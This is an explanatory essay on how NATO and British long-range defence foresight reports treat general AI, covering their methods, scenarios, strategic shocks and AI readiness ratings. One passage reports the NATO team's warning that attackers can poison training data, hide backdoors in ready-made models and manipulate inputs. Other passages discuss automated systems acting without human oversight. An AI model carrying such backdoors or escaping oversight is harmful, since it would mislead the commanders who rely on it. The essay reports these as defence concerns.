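# General AI in NATO and British Long-Range Defence Foresight

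## What are these foresight reports, and what do they mean by general AI?

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures. Governments and armed forces use it to test plans that span decades. A warship that a navy orders this year may still be at sea in the 2050s, so the navy needs some idea of what the world will be like then. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, and the British Ministry of Defence both publish strategic foresight. Three of their public reports, from 2023 and 2024, look 20 to 30 years ahead and discuss artificial intelligence at length.

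It is less obvious whether the reports cover general AI. The term (often AGI, for artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Such a system would affect nearly everything in a long-range defence plan, from the number of staff officers to the pace of weapons research, so a picture of 2043 or 2055 that includes it looks very different from one that doesn't.

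### Who writes the reports, and for whom

The oldest of the three comes from the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), the alliance's research arm, with a network of some 5,000 scientists and engineers. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) covers ten families of technology that could change defence over 20 years, including AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology and biotechnology. NATO calls these "emerging and disruptive technologies", or EDTs, and its defence ministers approved a core list of them in October 2019. NATO launched the report, STT23 for short, in Brussels on 22 March 2023 (NATO, 2023). It has two volumes, one with the summary and the other with the methods, the data and an appendix on each technology. The team wrote it for NATO and national leaders and for the people who run defence research, but also hoped it would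 be widely read outside the alliance. NATO announced the release of the STO's successor report, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, on 9 April 2025.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2023), or SFA23, covers the whole security environment to 2043, including climate, trade and the growth of cities. Only one chapter is about technology. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), in Norfolk, Virginia, works out how the alliance should fight in future, and the report is for defence planners, wargamers and the people who develop new military concepts. ACT produced earlier editions in 2013, 2015 and 2017, then none for six years. Work on the new edition began in October 2022, involved about 800 participants, and ended on 15 November 2023. A short public summary, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Charting NATO’s Strategic Course* (2023), came out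 a week later. The full text seems to have followed in January 2024, with a revision in May.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, published on 27 September 2024, looks furthest ahead of these reports, to 2055. It is 456 pages long and is the seventh edition of a series that began in 2003, so its short name is *GST 7* (2024). The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the ministry's think tank at Shrivenham, researched it with a team that included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden, and with help from 47 academic institutions. The report is for people who make long-term plans and policy in the ministry, elsewhere in government, and among Britain's allies.

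### What foresight is for

None of these teams claims to predict the future. DCDC's *GST 7* starts from the premise that prediction is impossible. Reding and colleagues call detailed prediction "a difficult task at best and impossible at worst", and NATO Allied Command Transformation concedes that the knowledge foresight produces "is not scientific". A forecaster names an event, a date and ideally a probability, so the forecast can later be checked against what happened. A foresight team describes several futures, most of which will never happen, and succeeds if readers notice an assumption they had made without thinking. If general AI arrived in 2032, that would not refute a foresight report that left it out, though its readers would have good reason to complain.

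Foresight and forecasting overlap, and STT23 comes close to forecasting. The STO team grades technologies on a readiness scale from 1 (basic principles have been observed) to 9 (the finished system has worked on real missions), and it surveyed its own network of experts about how technologies will develop. Wilton Park, a British government body that hosts policy conferences, describes the scientist's job in such work as giving a best estimate of when each capability will mature, which is effectively forecasting. One might expect such an exercise to include an opinion on general AI.

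Foresight differs from intelligence assessment, in which analysts judge what a particular state or group can do and intends to do, usually now or soon, and often from secret sources. The STO team used only open literature and its own expertise, and DCDC writes at the lowest classification it can so that more people can read the result. Doctrine is even less like foresight, because it guides commanders in using the forces they already have. Outsiders can easily confuse British doctrine with foresight because DCDC publishes both doctrine and *Global Strategic Trends*.

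How any of this reaches a plan is easiest to see in an example, and SFA23 has the parts of one. Start with a trend: armed forces are handing more of their command and decision-making to fast automated systems, because early adopters expect an advantage. ACT groups this with other technological trends under a driver of change, its term for a broad force behind many trends. This driver is called "The Age of AI" and is one of seven. The analysts then set the drivers in a scenario, a described possible future. The one they develop most fully is "pervasive competition", in which disruption is high and states cooperate little. In that world, they warn, software that automatically decides who is behind an attack could set off a crisis before any leader is able to step in. From there they draw an implication for the alliance: new technologies will probably raise the chance of unintended escalation.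 A planner who takes this seriously might write a requirement that a command system hold back any retaliatory step until an officer has confirmed who attacked. (The requirement is an illustration; ACT leaves that level of detail to others.)

No step in the chain requires general AI. Software that can do only one task could start the same crisis, which is partly why defence analysts can write so much about AI without mentioning general AI.

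### What official weight they carry

Reding and colleagues state that STT23 "does not represent the official opinion or position of NATO" or of any member government, and they offer it to leaders as considered advice. In *GST 7* (2024), DCDC similarly states that the findings are not the official policy of the British government or the Ministry of Defence. The notice in the sixth edition of the ministry's *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2018, added that the findings did represent DCDC's own view. The 2024 notice omits this, although in the acknowledgements the team accepts sole responsibility for the text.

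NATO Allied Command Transformation also calls SFA23 "a decidedly risk-oriented foresight study". Its analysts concentrated on the outcomes that would be hardest for the alliance, because defence planners have to prepare for those. SFA23 is therefore not a balanced estimate of how the next 20 years will go. This focus on risk seems to leave room for general AI, since analysts can include a risk without thinking it likely.

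People use these documents despite their disclaimers. According to ACT, earlier editions of its analysis informed NATO's and member states' defence planning, as well as the Warfighting Capstone Concept, the alliance's 20-year vision of its military development, which heads of state and government approved in 2021. DCDC says its own series has informed British national security strategies and risk assessments, and early findings from the seventh edition went into the government's 2023 update of its foreign and defence policy. The UK Ministry of Defence said on its web page for *Global Strategic Trends* that the new edition would be an important body of evidence for the newly announced Strategic Defence Review.

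Leaving general AI out of one of these reports affects which futures planners have to consider when they start work. It does not mean that NATO or the British government has ruled that general AI will not arrive, and a paragraph about it would commit nobody to anything. The disclaimers also remove one possible excuse for the omission, because authors who do not speak for their governments are freer than most officials to raise a prospect that sounds far-fetched.

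### Narrow, frontier, general and superintelligent

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as finding tumours in scans or picking out vehicles in drone footage. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* reports that AI systems had historically managed only one task or a small range of related ones. The UK Government Office for Science based the report on research and interviews with experts between April and September 2023.

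The UK government defines frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023, these were mostly very large neural networks of the kind behind chatbots. A model no longer counts as frontier AI once enough better models have appeared.

The standard for general AI is human ability, and "human-level AI" usually means the same thing. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. General AI is easily confused with "general-purpose" and "generative" AI. A general-purpose model can attempt many kinds of task but may do a lot of them badly, so it need not be general AI. Generative AI, a term that DCDC uses often, is AI that produces text, images or other media. The glossary in *GST 7* covers abbreviations and international organisations and has no entry for any kind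 of AI.

Even people who measure general AI against human ability disagree about which tasks count as intellectual, whether the machine has to match an average adult or a good professional, and how often it may fail. The Government Office for Science found that experts' definitions varied, so it expected any claim that a system had achieved general AI to be contested. The predictions it collected for the first general AI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Some of that range must reflect disagreement about the technology, but some surely comes from people defining general AI differently. Many of those who said that general AI was close also had a commercial interest in the models that were supposed to lead to it, and a company that wants investors benefits when its product looks powerful.

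Another difficulty is that machines improve unevenly. The same paper allows for future models that far surpass people at some tasks and lag behind them at others. By most definitions these would not be general AI, even if they had a large effect on a war.

### Why a long discussion of AI can leave general AI out

The Government Office for Science argued that the risk from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A model could be dangerous or disruptive without being general AI, so the office said that a focus on the concept "may not be productive" and framed its paper around capabilities.

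Defence analysts have an extra reason to do the same, because they tend to organise technology by military function. The AI appendix in STT23 is 18 pages long, and much of its discussion of military uses covers individual tasks, such as planning trajectories for drones, managing spare parts, helping medics with a diagnosis and detecting chemical agents. Analysts can keep adding tasks to a list like this for a long time without having to ask what would follow if one system could do nearly all of them.

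The argument from capabilities is sound for somebody judging a particular model, but weaker for a planner looking ahead to 2043 or 2055, because breadth has effects of its own. A tool that does one staff officer's job saves one post, but a system that does most staff officers' jobs raises the questions of how large a headquarters should be and what advantage a country gets from having more trained people than its rival. A planner who adds up narrow tools one at a time may never reach those questions. The Government Office for Science gave general AI ten numbered paragraphs, including who expects it and what might bring it about, and then explained why it preferred another frame, so readers who disagree can examine and dispute its reasoning.

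A fair reading of a foresight report therefore has to establish whether it names general AI (under that term or as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence), describes the effects of general AI without naming it, or covers only narrow and present-day systems and improvements to them.

It is easy to check whether a report names general AI, and a mention counts even if the report raises the idea only to set it aside. Deciding whether a report describes general AI takes more judgement. The effects described must require AI with broad abilities, such as AI that could staff most of a headquarters or carry a research programme from first idea to working prototype. Superhuman skill at a single kind of work is not enough, so DCDC's expectation in *GST 7* that AI will surpass people on image-based tasks by 2030 counts as narrow AI. Widespread unemployment is harder to classify because it could result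 from general AI or from many narrow tools arriving in the same decade. Where a report does not specify the cause, generous and strict readers will classify the passage differently.

Concluding that general AI is absent requires reading the entire public text, including appendices and footnotes, because a single sentence about it would overturn the conclusion. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the public text. ACT intends SFA23 to support further classified analysis, and DCDC expects to keep some of the follow-up papers to GST 7 secret. General AI may well appear in that analysis or those papers.

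## What does NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis say about general AI?

SFA23 does not mention general AI. Its written text, from the foreword through the bibliography, never uses that term, "AGI", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". (This does not cover the small labels inside the charts.) The bibliography lists about a dozen works on AI and autonomous weapons, on subjects such as computer chips, disinformation, robots in mines and the amount of water ChatGPT uses, but none of their titles refers to general AI. The term is also absent from the short summary of the AI chapter that NATO Allied Command Transformation published on its website as *Strategic Foresight Analysis Topics* (2023).

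The report discusses other kinds of AI in six of its seven chapters on drivers of change, all but the one on climate. ACT could still have described general AI without naming it.

### How ACT made the report

Over about 13 months of research, ACT held seven workshops, a conference and a seminar in cities including Washington, Helsinki and Bucharest. One contributor recalls in The Voroscope's *NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) that about 20 reviewers also read drafts and suggested changes.

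The team adapted the University of Houston's Framework Foresight method. Analysts begin with an assessment of the present and of recent shocks, which here were the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They then scan for trends, look for the forces behind them and work out what those forces mean for the organisation. ACT's analysts found 170 trends using AI-assisted scanning software. They examined how the trends might combine and kept the ones that mattered most to the alliance's security.

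The Strategic Foresight Analysis derives its seven drivers from these. One is "The Age of AI", which also covers other new technologies. The others are climate breakdown, scarce resources, the splitting of the world economy into rival blocs, the growing power of networks outside state control, a scramble for areas that no state owns (such as the high seas and outer space), and an international order in transition.

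Judging by ACT's descriptions, none of the meetings was about AI; the one in Helsinki was about the long-term effects of Russia's war. A discussion of general AI would have been timely, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after the research began, and general AI was a common topic in newspapers by the following spring.

### The Four Worlds

NATO Allied Command Transformation built a model called the "Four Worlds" to compare possible futures. The model has two variables, disruption and cooperation. Disruption is how much climate breakdown, scarcity and new technology upset states and societies. Cooperation is how willing states are to deal with such problems together. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

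| Scenario | Disruption | Cooperation | What ACT did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmenting world | Low | Low | Took it as the starting point, but doubted that it would last |
| Pervasive competition | High | Low | Called it the most likely and explored it in detail |
| Global cooperation | High | High | Sketched it briefly and left it for a later study |
| Better angels of our nature | Low | High | Dropped it after initial testing |

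"Better angels of our nature" shares its name with Steven Pinker's book on the decline of violence, which is in the bibliography. ACT's analysts rejected this scenario because they were certain that disruption would increase and saw no sign that the alliance's rivals were becoming friendlier. They also thought "Global cooperation" improbable while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and China was growing more assertive. "Fragmenting world" is the situation that NATO's leaders described in their 2022 Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the alliance's purpose and tasks. It could continue only if no major shocks occurred, and the analysts thought that unlikely.

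ACT built the report around the "Pervasive competition" scenario for two reasons. It seemed the most likely future, because workshop participants were overwhelmingly pessimistic about the short and medium term. It was also the most informative for planners, because it would confront the alliance with the hardest problems. A scenario's difficulty doesn't make it more likely, and ACT gives the scenarios no numerical probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much of the choice rests on likelihood and how much on usefulness.

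None of the four scenarios depends on how capable AI becomes, because technology enters the model only as a source of disruption, like drought. A world with general AI and one with much better drones could both count as highly disrupted, and if states failed to cooperate, both would be cases of "Pervasive competition".

ACT also used a wargaming model called the "Four Wars" to study how rivals might combine military, economic and other means. The public text does not describe the four wars.

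### What ACT expects of AI by 2043

The chapter on "The Age of AI" is eight pages long and covers quantum technology, 3D printing and biotechnology as well as AI. ACT starts its discussion of AI with military advantage. It expects countries that build AI into their existing weapons to gain a great deal, and techniques for countering AI to lag behind. The examples are separate jobs for separate machines, such as steering uncrewed ships and aircraft, running personnel systems, scheduling maintenance, directing swarms of drones and making cyberattacks more destructive. The oddest example is that AI might "deploy" high-altitude nuclear bursts to create an electromagnetic pulse.

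The Strategic Foresight Analysis expects the advantage to be greatest for those who adopt the technology early in command and decision-making. Its military chapter describes "augmented" decision-making, which suggests officers who decide faster with a machine's help. The analysis does not consider a system that could take over most of the officers' work.

ACT also worries about speed. It points to the automated attribution of attacks, the opacity of such systems, and the temptation to use them before anyone understands the consequences. A government close to military defeat or economic collapse will probably accept more risk than others. Some adversaries may be able to intervene and choose not to. In the chapter on the international order, ACT argues that a cyberattack on a nuclear system, or a disinformation campaign run with AI, could lead one nuclear power to misread another. It proposes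 keeping people in charge of critical decisions.

ACT uses the phrase "lack of human oversight" to describe people losing control because events move too fast, or because they delegated a decision they should have kept. This differs from the fear, familiar from the debate about advanced AI, of losing control over a machine more capable than its makers. The problems ACT describes don't require general AI. Automated trading, for example, can crash a stock market without any of the software understanding what a share is.

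ACT also expects AI to spread widely. It cites historical data showing that poorer countries acquire a larger share of modern military technology than their income per head would suggest. Armed groups and smugglers already use drones with AI, and the technology attracts them because it is cheap and easy to buy. Terrorist networks could use AI to recruit and to communicate more efficiently, although their messages should also become easier to intercept.

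Elsewhere in the chapter, however, ACT predicts that only a handful of nations will be able to supply themselves with the critical technologies. The two expectations are compatible if they apply to different technologies. Drones that recognise vehicles might spread widely, for example, while only a few nations could make the advanced chips that large models run on. General AI could follow either pattern. The balance of power in 2043 would be very different if only a few rich states and companies had it than if every militia did. ACT's account of how technology spreads doesn't help planners decide which case to expect.

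ACT believes private companies lead the field and will continue to do so. Companies in democracies will probably keep investing more than state-led economies do. Armed forces will come to depend on firms they don't control, which might not keep supplying them in a war. Democratic governments will offer companies incentives and leave them largely free, while authoritarian governments will give them orders. State control makes companies easier to use as an instrument of the state but less likely to innovate.

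These pages include two charts from the statistics site Our World in Data, one on private investment in AI and the other on how AI has improved at recognising language and images. The accompanying text does not discuss where these trends might lead over the next 20 years.

ACT returns to disinformation throughout the report. Generative AI makes it cheap to sow confusion on a large scale, and the countermeasures, which will also have to use AI, will take increasingly long to deploy. ACT foresees "disposable" social movements created for a single political purpose, personalised propaganda, and an information environment so full of false material that even honest users can't rely on it. It hopes that AI will help detect some falsehoods. All this was a reasonable extrapolation from what language models and image generators could already do in 2023.

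ACT's assumptions about what AI can do are clearest in its passages on labour. It expects new technology to put people out of work in "specific sectors" and many of the new jobs to go to people with technical skills, so workers may have to retrain. It also expects armed forces to be short of skilled people because populations are ageing, recruits are less fit and civilian employers compete for the same staff. This shortage may speed up automation, especially in logistics, but ACT still lists the shortage among the main challenges to military power up to 2043. It suggests that rich countries will need more migrants for the wider economy.

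General AI would change that forecast. If machines could do most intellectual work about as well as people, a headquarters would hardly lack analysts or planners, though it might still be short of mechanics and infantry. The workforce forecast therefore fits a world where general AI has not arrived by 2043, or arrived too late to affect recruitment. ACT does not state this assumption, so a planner who uses the forecast may adopt it without noticing.

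### The strategic shocks

For each driver NATO Allied Command Transformation lists several strategic shocks, sudden events that would overturn planning assumptions. There are 29 in all. A team that considered general AI possible but unlikely could have put it here without changing anything else in the report. The four shocks under "The Age of AI" are these:

- Misinformation and disinformation spread out of control, thanks to AI, big data and advanced language models, and set off serious political or social unrest.
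- Fast, interconnected automated systems cause an escalation or an unintended crisis because people do not oversee them properly.
- Somebody who expects an imminent confrontation uses an emerging technology in an unforeseen way to gain an advantage.
- Somebody uses an emerging technology with effects of mass destruction, and manages to conceal this for a long time.

The shocks about unrest and automated escalation require only narrow AI. The two about surprise and concealment cover "any" emerging or disruptive technology, which would include general AI, but also an engineered virus or a new way of breaking codes. ACT does not give an example involving general AI, such as a state building it in secret and using it on the eve of a war. Because the wording covers every new technology, planners have no reason to think of general AI in particular.

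AI is also relevant to some of the shocks under other drivers. ACT's shocks under the international order include a surprise attack that uses masses of autonomous weapons against high-value targets. ACT thinks a major war would be more likely to start through miscalculation or unintended escalation than by design. One shock under human networks is a rival winning without fighting by breaking a nation's cohesion through the media and online. AI would help a rival do this, although ACT does not mention AI when describing the shock.

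In another shock, under the scramble for the commons, "autonomous actors" driven by "alternative ideologies or beliefs" paralyse physical and digital infrastructure through cyberspace. ACT almost certainly meant people, though a reader in 2026 might take these actors for AI agents with goals of their own. Elsewhere in the report, ACT uses "autonomous" for companies, terrorist groups and other bodies that act independently of governments, and it never attributes an ideology to a machine.

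All 29 shocks concern what states, groups or badly supervised systems might do with technology that exists or that ACT assumes will exist, and none is a sudden advance in what AI can do.

### Existential damage

ACT comes closest to discussing general AI in the military chapter, in a list of ways that technology will change war. One item groups generative AI with bio-toxins, human enhancement, quantum technology, directed-energy weapons and engineered pandemics. ACT warns that these will have "the power to wield existential damage to societies". It calls such events low-probability and high-impact, and expects governments to struggle to develop countermeasures fast enough.

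The warning is startling and hard to interpret. The six technologies have little in common. An engineered pandemic could clearly threaten a society's existence, but it is less clear how a laser weapon would. ACT does not explain how any of the technologies would pose such a threat, or say which event involving generative AI it means.

In the rest of the report, generative AI is mainly a means of producing false content. The passage therefore most likely means that large amounts of such content could destroy the trust that holds a society together. "Existential" would then refer to political collapse, not human extinction. Cheap, convincing text and video would be enough to cause such a collapse, and systems far short of general AI can produce them. On this reading, the passage does not describe general AI, although it uses the vocabulary of people who worry about it.

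On a more generous reading, ACT's analysts may have had in mind the debate of 2023, when many developers expected generative models to lead to general AI and some called the danger existential. If so, they repeated the alarm but left out the reason for it, which is that later systems might do far more than generate content. They also left the warning out of the main findings and the strategic shocks, where busy readers would be most likely to see it.

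ACT is much firmer about the climate. Its first main finding is that climate breakdown and biodiversity loss are the most consequential challenge and, in the long term, the "most likely existential challenge". In the chapters on the drivers, it calls this a challenge for humanity, not just for societies. The climate chapter is shorter than the AI chapter, at five pages to eight, but it has better support. It reproduces projections for warming of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 degrees from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. ACT gives no comparable projection of what AI will be able to do in 2033 or 2043.

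ACT calls climate change the most likely existential challenge but does not show how it compared climate change with other challenges. The ranking may well be right. Climate change is already under way and scientists can measure it, whereas AI had no equivalent of the UN's climate panel in 2023. But the ranking does not show how likely ACT thought a catastrophe involving general AI was, or whether anyone on the team had considered the question.

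ACT gives no reason for omitting general AI from the Strategic Foresight Analysis. Its resemblance to science fiction can't have been the only reason, because ACT speculates about other things. ACT discusses helium-3 from the Moon as a fuel that could change the geography of world energy, and expects demand for metals and water to drive mining in space within 20 years. It also imagines Russian satellites that pose as dead ones while they wait to attack, and a solar eruption that cripples every electrical system.

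### Earlier and later editions

According to *Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO* (2026), an article about the assumptions behind the analyses, the 2013, 2015 and 2017 editions each looked 20 years ahead and examined political, human, technological, economic and environmental trends. AI had no theme of its own in those editions. ACT replaced the themes in 2023 because the trends had become too interconnected to sort that way, and it named one of the new drivers "The Age of AI". This change shows that ACT's analysts had come to think AI more important, but not that they had begun to think of it as something more general, since a remark on general AI could have gone under the technological theme just as easily.

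ACT intended SFA23 to start a two-year cycle, so another edition was due in 2025, but it does not seem to have published one. Participants at its October 2025 foresight conference in Rome still built on the 2023 analysis, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allied Foresight Conference 2025* (2025). ACT's foresight web page describes conferences and regional studies but no newer edition.

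NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AFC 25 report* (2026), its record of the Rome meeting, gives some idea of how the command's thinking has developed. More than 220 people took part. In a session on the great powers, they compared three scenarios: open conflict, a deal in which the powers divide the world into spheres of influence, and pervasive competition, which they again considered the most likely. The scenarios differ in how the United States, China and Russia treat one another, so AI was no more decisive than in the Four Worlds.

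The published notes on the sessions don't mention general AI, though it had a better chance of coming up in the keynote by Gabriele Rizzo, a futurist whom ACT also credits in SFA23. Rizzo argued that planners miss futures because they avoid scenarios that are plausible but taboo, and that they should rehearse "preposterous" ones. He gave three examples. In one, fusion or another breakthrough makes energy abundant and ruins the oil states. In another, automated factories and mines in space free industrial power from the Earth. In the third, advances in biology and materials produce infrastructure that can adapt, hide or serve as a weapon. A planner could make a similar case for rehearsing general AI.

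The closest remark comes from a session on science fiction, art and comics. Its summary lists "AI agency", presumably AI that acts on its own, among the subjects that artists raise but formal foresight methods "struggle to capture early". This is a fair criticism of SFA23, and it comes from a conference that ACT co-hosted.

The next conference took place in Berlin in June 2026. AI was one of six session topics, alongside special operations forces, energy resilience, demography, climate effects and biotechnology. NATO Allied Command Transformation's account of the meeting, *NATO Allied Foresight Conference to Turn Future Insight into Alliance Advantage* (2026), mentions workshops on weak signals and on preposterous futures but does not report what the participants thought AI might become.

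In Rome, officials from ACT, the STO and the British Ministry of Defence held a classified panel on how NATO gets from the Strategic Foresight Analysis to the forces it will need. ACT published no notes on it.

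## What do NATO's Science and Technology Trends reports say about general AI?

Unlike ACT's analysts, NATO's scientists mention general AI. Reding and colleagues mention it four times in the AI appendix of STT23, including once on a card where they ask readers to imagine that it already exists and has overtaken humanity. They never say when it might arrive or how likely it is. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's 2025 report has one sentence on the subject.

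The lack of a date is odd, because the team did estimate when technologies in all ten families would mature, AI included.

### How the STO rates a technology

Reding and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 articles, books and reports. They relied heavily on almost a hundred "technology watch cards", short notes in which STO specialists judge how mature a technology is and how NATO or an adversary might use it. They also used the results of a February 2021 online wargame in which more than 200 players, divided among four military scenarios, assessed 27 technologies. They used a software tool called STEAM to identify trends in scientific publishing over the previous five years. They consider their results "more indicative than definitive", partly because they covered only work in English.

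The team split each family of technology into smaller areas and gave each area three ratings: its present level on the nine-point readiness scale, its horizon (the years in which it should mature), and its impact on military capability. A "moderate" impact improves some important quality, such as speed, range or accuracy, by 10 to 50 per cent, and a "high" one by 50 to 100 per cent. A "revolutionary" impact more than doubles it, or lets armed forces do something that people had thought impractical or impossible. The team admits that this impact scale is somewhat subjective.

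Many of the ratings come from a survey that opened in early September 2022 and closed at the beginning of November, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Roughly 400 of the STO's experts replied, about 8 per cent. They rated only the technologies they knew or cared about, so the number who rated AI was probably smaller. To rate impact, Reding and colleagues also relied on the ratings in the 2020 edition, although they write that AI had since evolved "in surprising directions".

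These are the results for AI:

| Area of AI | Impact | Readiness level now | Expected to mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later |
| Applications | High | 5–6 | 2025–2030 |
| Countering an opponent's AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2030–2035 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later |

Levels 3 and 4 mean that researchers have a proof of concept or a component that works in the laboratory. At levels 5 and 6, they are testing the technology in more realistic conditions.

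The forecast "Advanced AI, 2035 or later" covers far too broad a category to be read as a forecast of general AI. The category is so broad that nobody can say what would have to happen in 2035 for the forecast to come true. Reding and colleagues include linear regression, a statistical method about two centuries old, along with decision trees and many kinds of neural network. They list transformers, the type of network behind large language models, last in a parenthesis about a different type of network.

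The team also expects future technology to be intelligent, interconnected, decentralised and digital. It took these four themes from the 2020 edition and found that they fitted well with a 2022 list of emerging technologies from the consultancy Gartner. "Intelligent" is the theme closest to general AI, but it is loose enough to cover both a sea mine that recognises ships by their sound and a machine that could replace a general staff.

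### Where general AI comes up

Reding and colleagues refer to general AI, or something close to it, in these places in the second volume of STT23. They give no date or probability with any of the references.

| Page | Context | What it amounts to | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Replies from the STO's expert panels | One panel lists "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" as emergent or disruptive | The panel |
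| 26 | Keywords for AI | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" is a search term | None |
| 30 | History of AI methods | The newest methods lead towards general AI | None |
| 39 | Threats from adversaries | Brain-like chips and models put both sides on a path to general AI | One reference |
| 43 | Discussion cards | General AI exists and surpasses humanity | None |

The panel may have meant general AI, or only a general-purpose model. Listing the keyword does not commit the team to any claim, since the list is there to help readers look things up.

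The passage on page 30 is part of a history of AI in three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules for a computer to follow. In the second, programs learned statistical patterns from data, which made them better at perceiving things but worse at reasoning. The third wave is supposed to combine the strengths of both, and Reding and colleagues describe this as movement "towards general artificial intelligence". A system can belong to the third wave without being general AI, since their examples include autonomous vehicles and cyber agents. They are also inconsistent about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which they place in the second wave and then give as an example of the third. Readers can't tell from this history how far the systems of 2023 were from general AI.

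On page 39, the team suggests another route to general AI, through neuromorphic computing, which uses chips and models that imitate the brain. Of the four mentions in the appendix, this is the only one with a reference and the only one where the team expresses any worry, about unspecified "long-term implications". Neither this route nor the previous one goes through generative models, which many developers expected to lead to general AI.

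The card on page 43 goes furthest: "General AI has been achieved, with AI surpassing the capabilities of humanity." This treats general AI and superintelligence as one event, though they might arrive years apart. The card is one of twelve that Reding and colleagues wrote to stimulate discussion or for use in a wargame, so it is not a forecast. The AI has a task on each of the other eleven, such as translating for soldiers, routing vehicles or feeding false data to an enemy's AI, but on this one it has no task and no stated controller. Players who drew it would have more to discuss than with any other card, but less information to work from. Still, ACT included nothing like it among its 29 strategic shocks.

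The AI appendix does not use "strong AI", "superintelligence" or "singularity". It uses "human-level" and "super-human" once each, both for narrow skills. The team claims that language processing had already reached human-level performance, a strong claim for early 2023, but gives no reference. They also expect AI, combined with big data and quantum computing, to analyse information at a super-human level. The next appendix, on robots and autonomous systems, does not refer to general AI in its overview or its discussion of military uses.

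### The AI that the STO expects by 2043

STT23 names general AI, but most of what its team expects AI to do in the next 20 years is narrow. Programs will suggest courses of action to commanders, tailor training to each soldier, and help intelligence analysts map social networks. Robots may clear explosives from cities without help. Brain-like chips may let small machines perceive a scene as well as a person can.

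Reding and colleagues make bolder predictions about autonomous systems. They describe a future in which networks and advanced AI let every soldier act as a squad and every ship as a task group. They expect software agents to attack and defend computer networks, and machines to take over jobs that are "dull, dirty, dangerous or dear". In the short and medium term, they think semi-autonomous systems will matter more than fully autonomous ones. They also report that the unmanned systems of 2023 often needed more people than they saved and added to their operators' mental load. Better autonomy should fix this, but a drone that needs fewer operators would still be far less capable than a machine that could replace most of a headquarters.

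Three items are harder to classify:

- One of the cards describes a virtual adviser that supports commanders with "human-like reasoning" in real time. This is a demanding job but only one job, so it counts as narrow.
- Another card describes AI that helps with the exploration, simulation and experiments in a research programme, appears as a co-author and may hold patents. A machine that deserves a patent has presumably had the idea itself. Generous readers could call this general AI in all but name, though "co-author" suggests that people are still doing part of the work.
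- In a list of areas where AI will be disruptive, the team includes "using AI to bootstrap the development of AI". If each generation of AI helped to build a better one, narrow systems might lead to general AI sooner than a steady trend would suggest.

The last of these could have mattered most to a 20-year forecast, but Reding and colleagues give it only half a line, alongside database design and cloud computing, and don't discuss where it might lead.

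### What holds AI back

The team writes much more about AI's weaknesses, beginning with brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail when conditions differ from those of its training. For instance, a program trained to spot tanks in summer may miss them in snow. This is dangerous in war because the enemy tries to create conditions the system wasn't trained for.

Another weakness is that armed forces often lack suitable training data, and systems that learn from examples are only as good as the examples. Reding and colleagues write that attackers can also "poison" training data or hide backdoors in free, ready-made models, which a developer might unknowingly build into a military system. Even when the training is sound, small changes deliberately made to a system's input can lead to a wrong recommendation.

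Many systems can't show how they reached an answer, so it is hard for an officer to know when to believe one. The team expects some people to reject good advice and others to rely on a flawed machine, and calls trust the "Achilles heel" of cooperation between people and AI. Machines also have to judge how far to trust people. Researchers want a machine to detect when it should hand control to a person and assess whether that person's instructions are reliable, but the autonomous systems of 2023 were poor at judging how urgently they needed help.

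Testing is difficult for similar reasons. An armed force approves a system after trials, but if the system goes on learning, it soon differs from the one that passed. Reding and colleagues say that developers will have to balance this ability to adapt against the need for approval, but they don't say how.

All this could lead to an "AI winter", a period when disappointed funders turn away from the field. Citing the 2020 edition, the team suggests that the next one could come in five to ten years. This is the closest they come to a dated forecast for the whole field. Their explanation is very hard to follow and uses an undefined term, "divergence methods", but in context they seem to fear that expectations had exceeded what AI could reliably do. They still rate AI's potential impact as high or revolutionary, and expect breakthroughs to fix many of its weaknesses.

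Brittleness is directly relevant to general AI, because a system that fails whenever the task changes can't do most intellectual work. But a machine could be opaque and easy to deceive, as people often are, and still do most jobs as well as they do. Problems of trust and testing affect whether an army would risk using general AI more than whether anyone could build it. These problems may not deter every army. Reding and colleagues expect adversaries to accept fewer legal and ethical limits than NATO does, and perhaps to use AI at every stage of an attack.

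### What STT23 inherited from the 2020 edition

The series began with the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *STO Tech Trends Report 2017* (2017). *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, the second edition, by Reding and Eaton, came out in March 2020. It named AI as one of eight technologies that would be major strategic disruptors over the next 20 years.

*Technology disruption*, a trade-press article by Lye, quotes the STO's view that AI, data, autonomy, space and hypersonics were "predominately disruptive in nature", because work on them already had a long history. In STT23, at least, the STO calls a technology "emerging" when it is at an early stage and "disruptive" when it is further along. "Disruptive" in this sense is a fair description of image recognition, but not of general AI, which did not exist at all in 2020. Classifying AI as a single technology means giving both the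 same label.

Reding worked on both editions, and his team describes STT23 as an update of the 2020 one. They kept its warning of an AI winter and its idea of using AI to develop AI, so the STO had published both possibilities before ChatGPT. An AI winter would slow progress, while using AI to develop AI could speed it up, but in 2023 the team repeated the two ideas no more than two pages apart without asking which was more likely. They dropped the 2020 edition's tracking of how much hype surrounded each technology because they thought it added little to the readiness levels.

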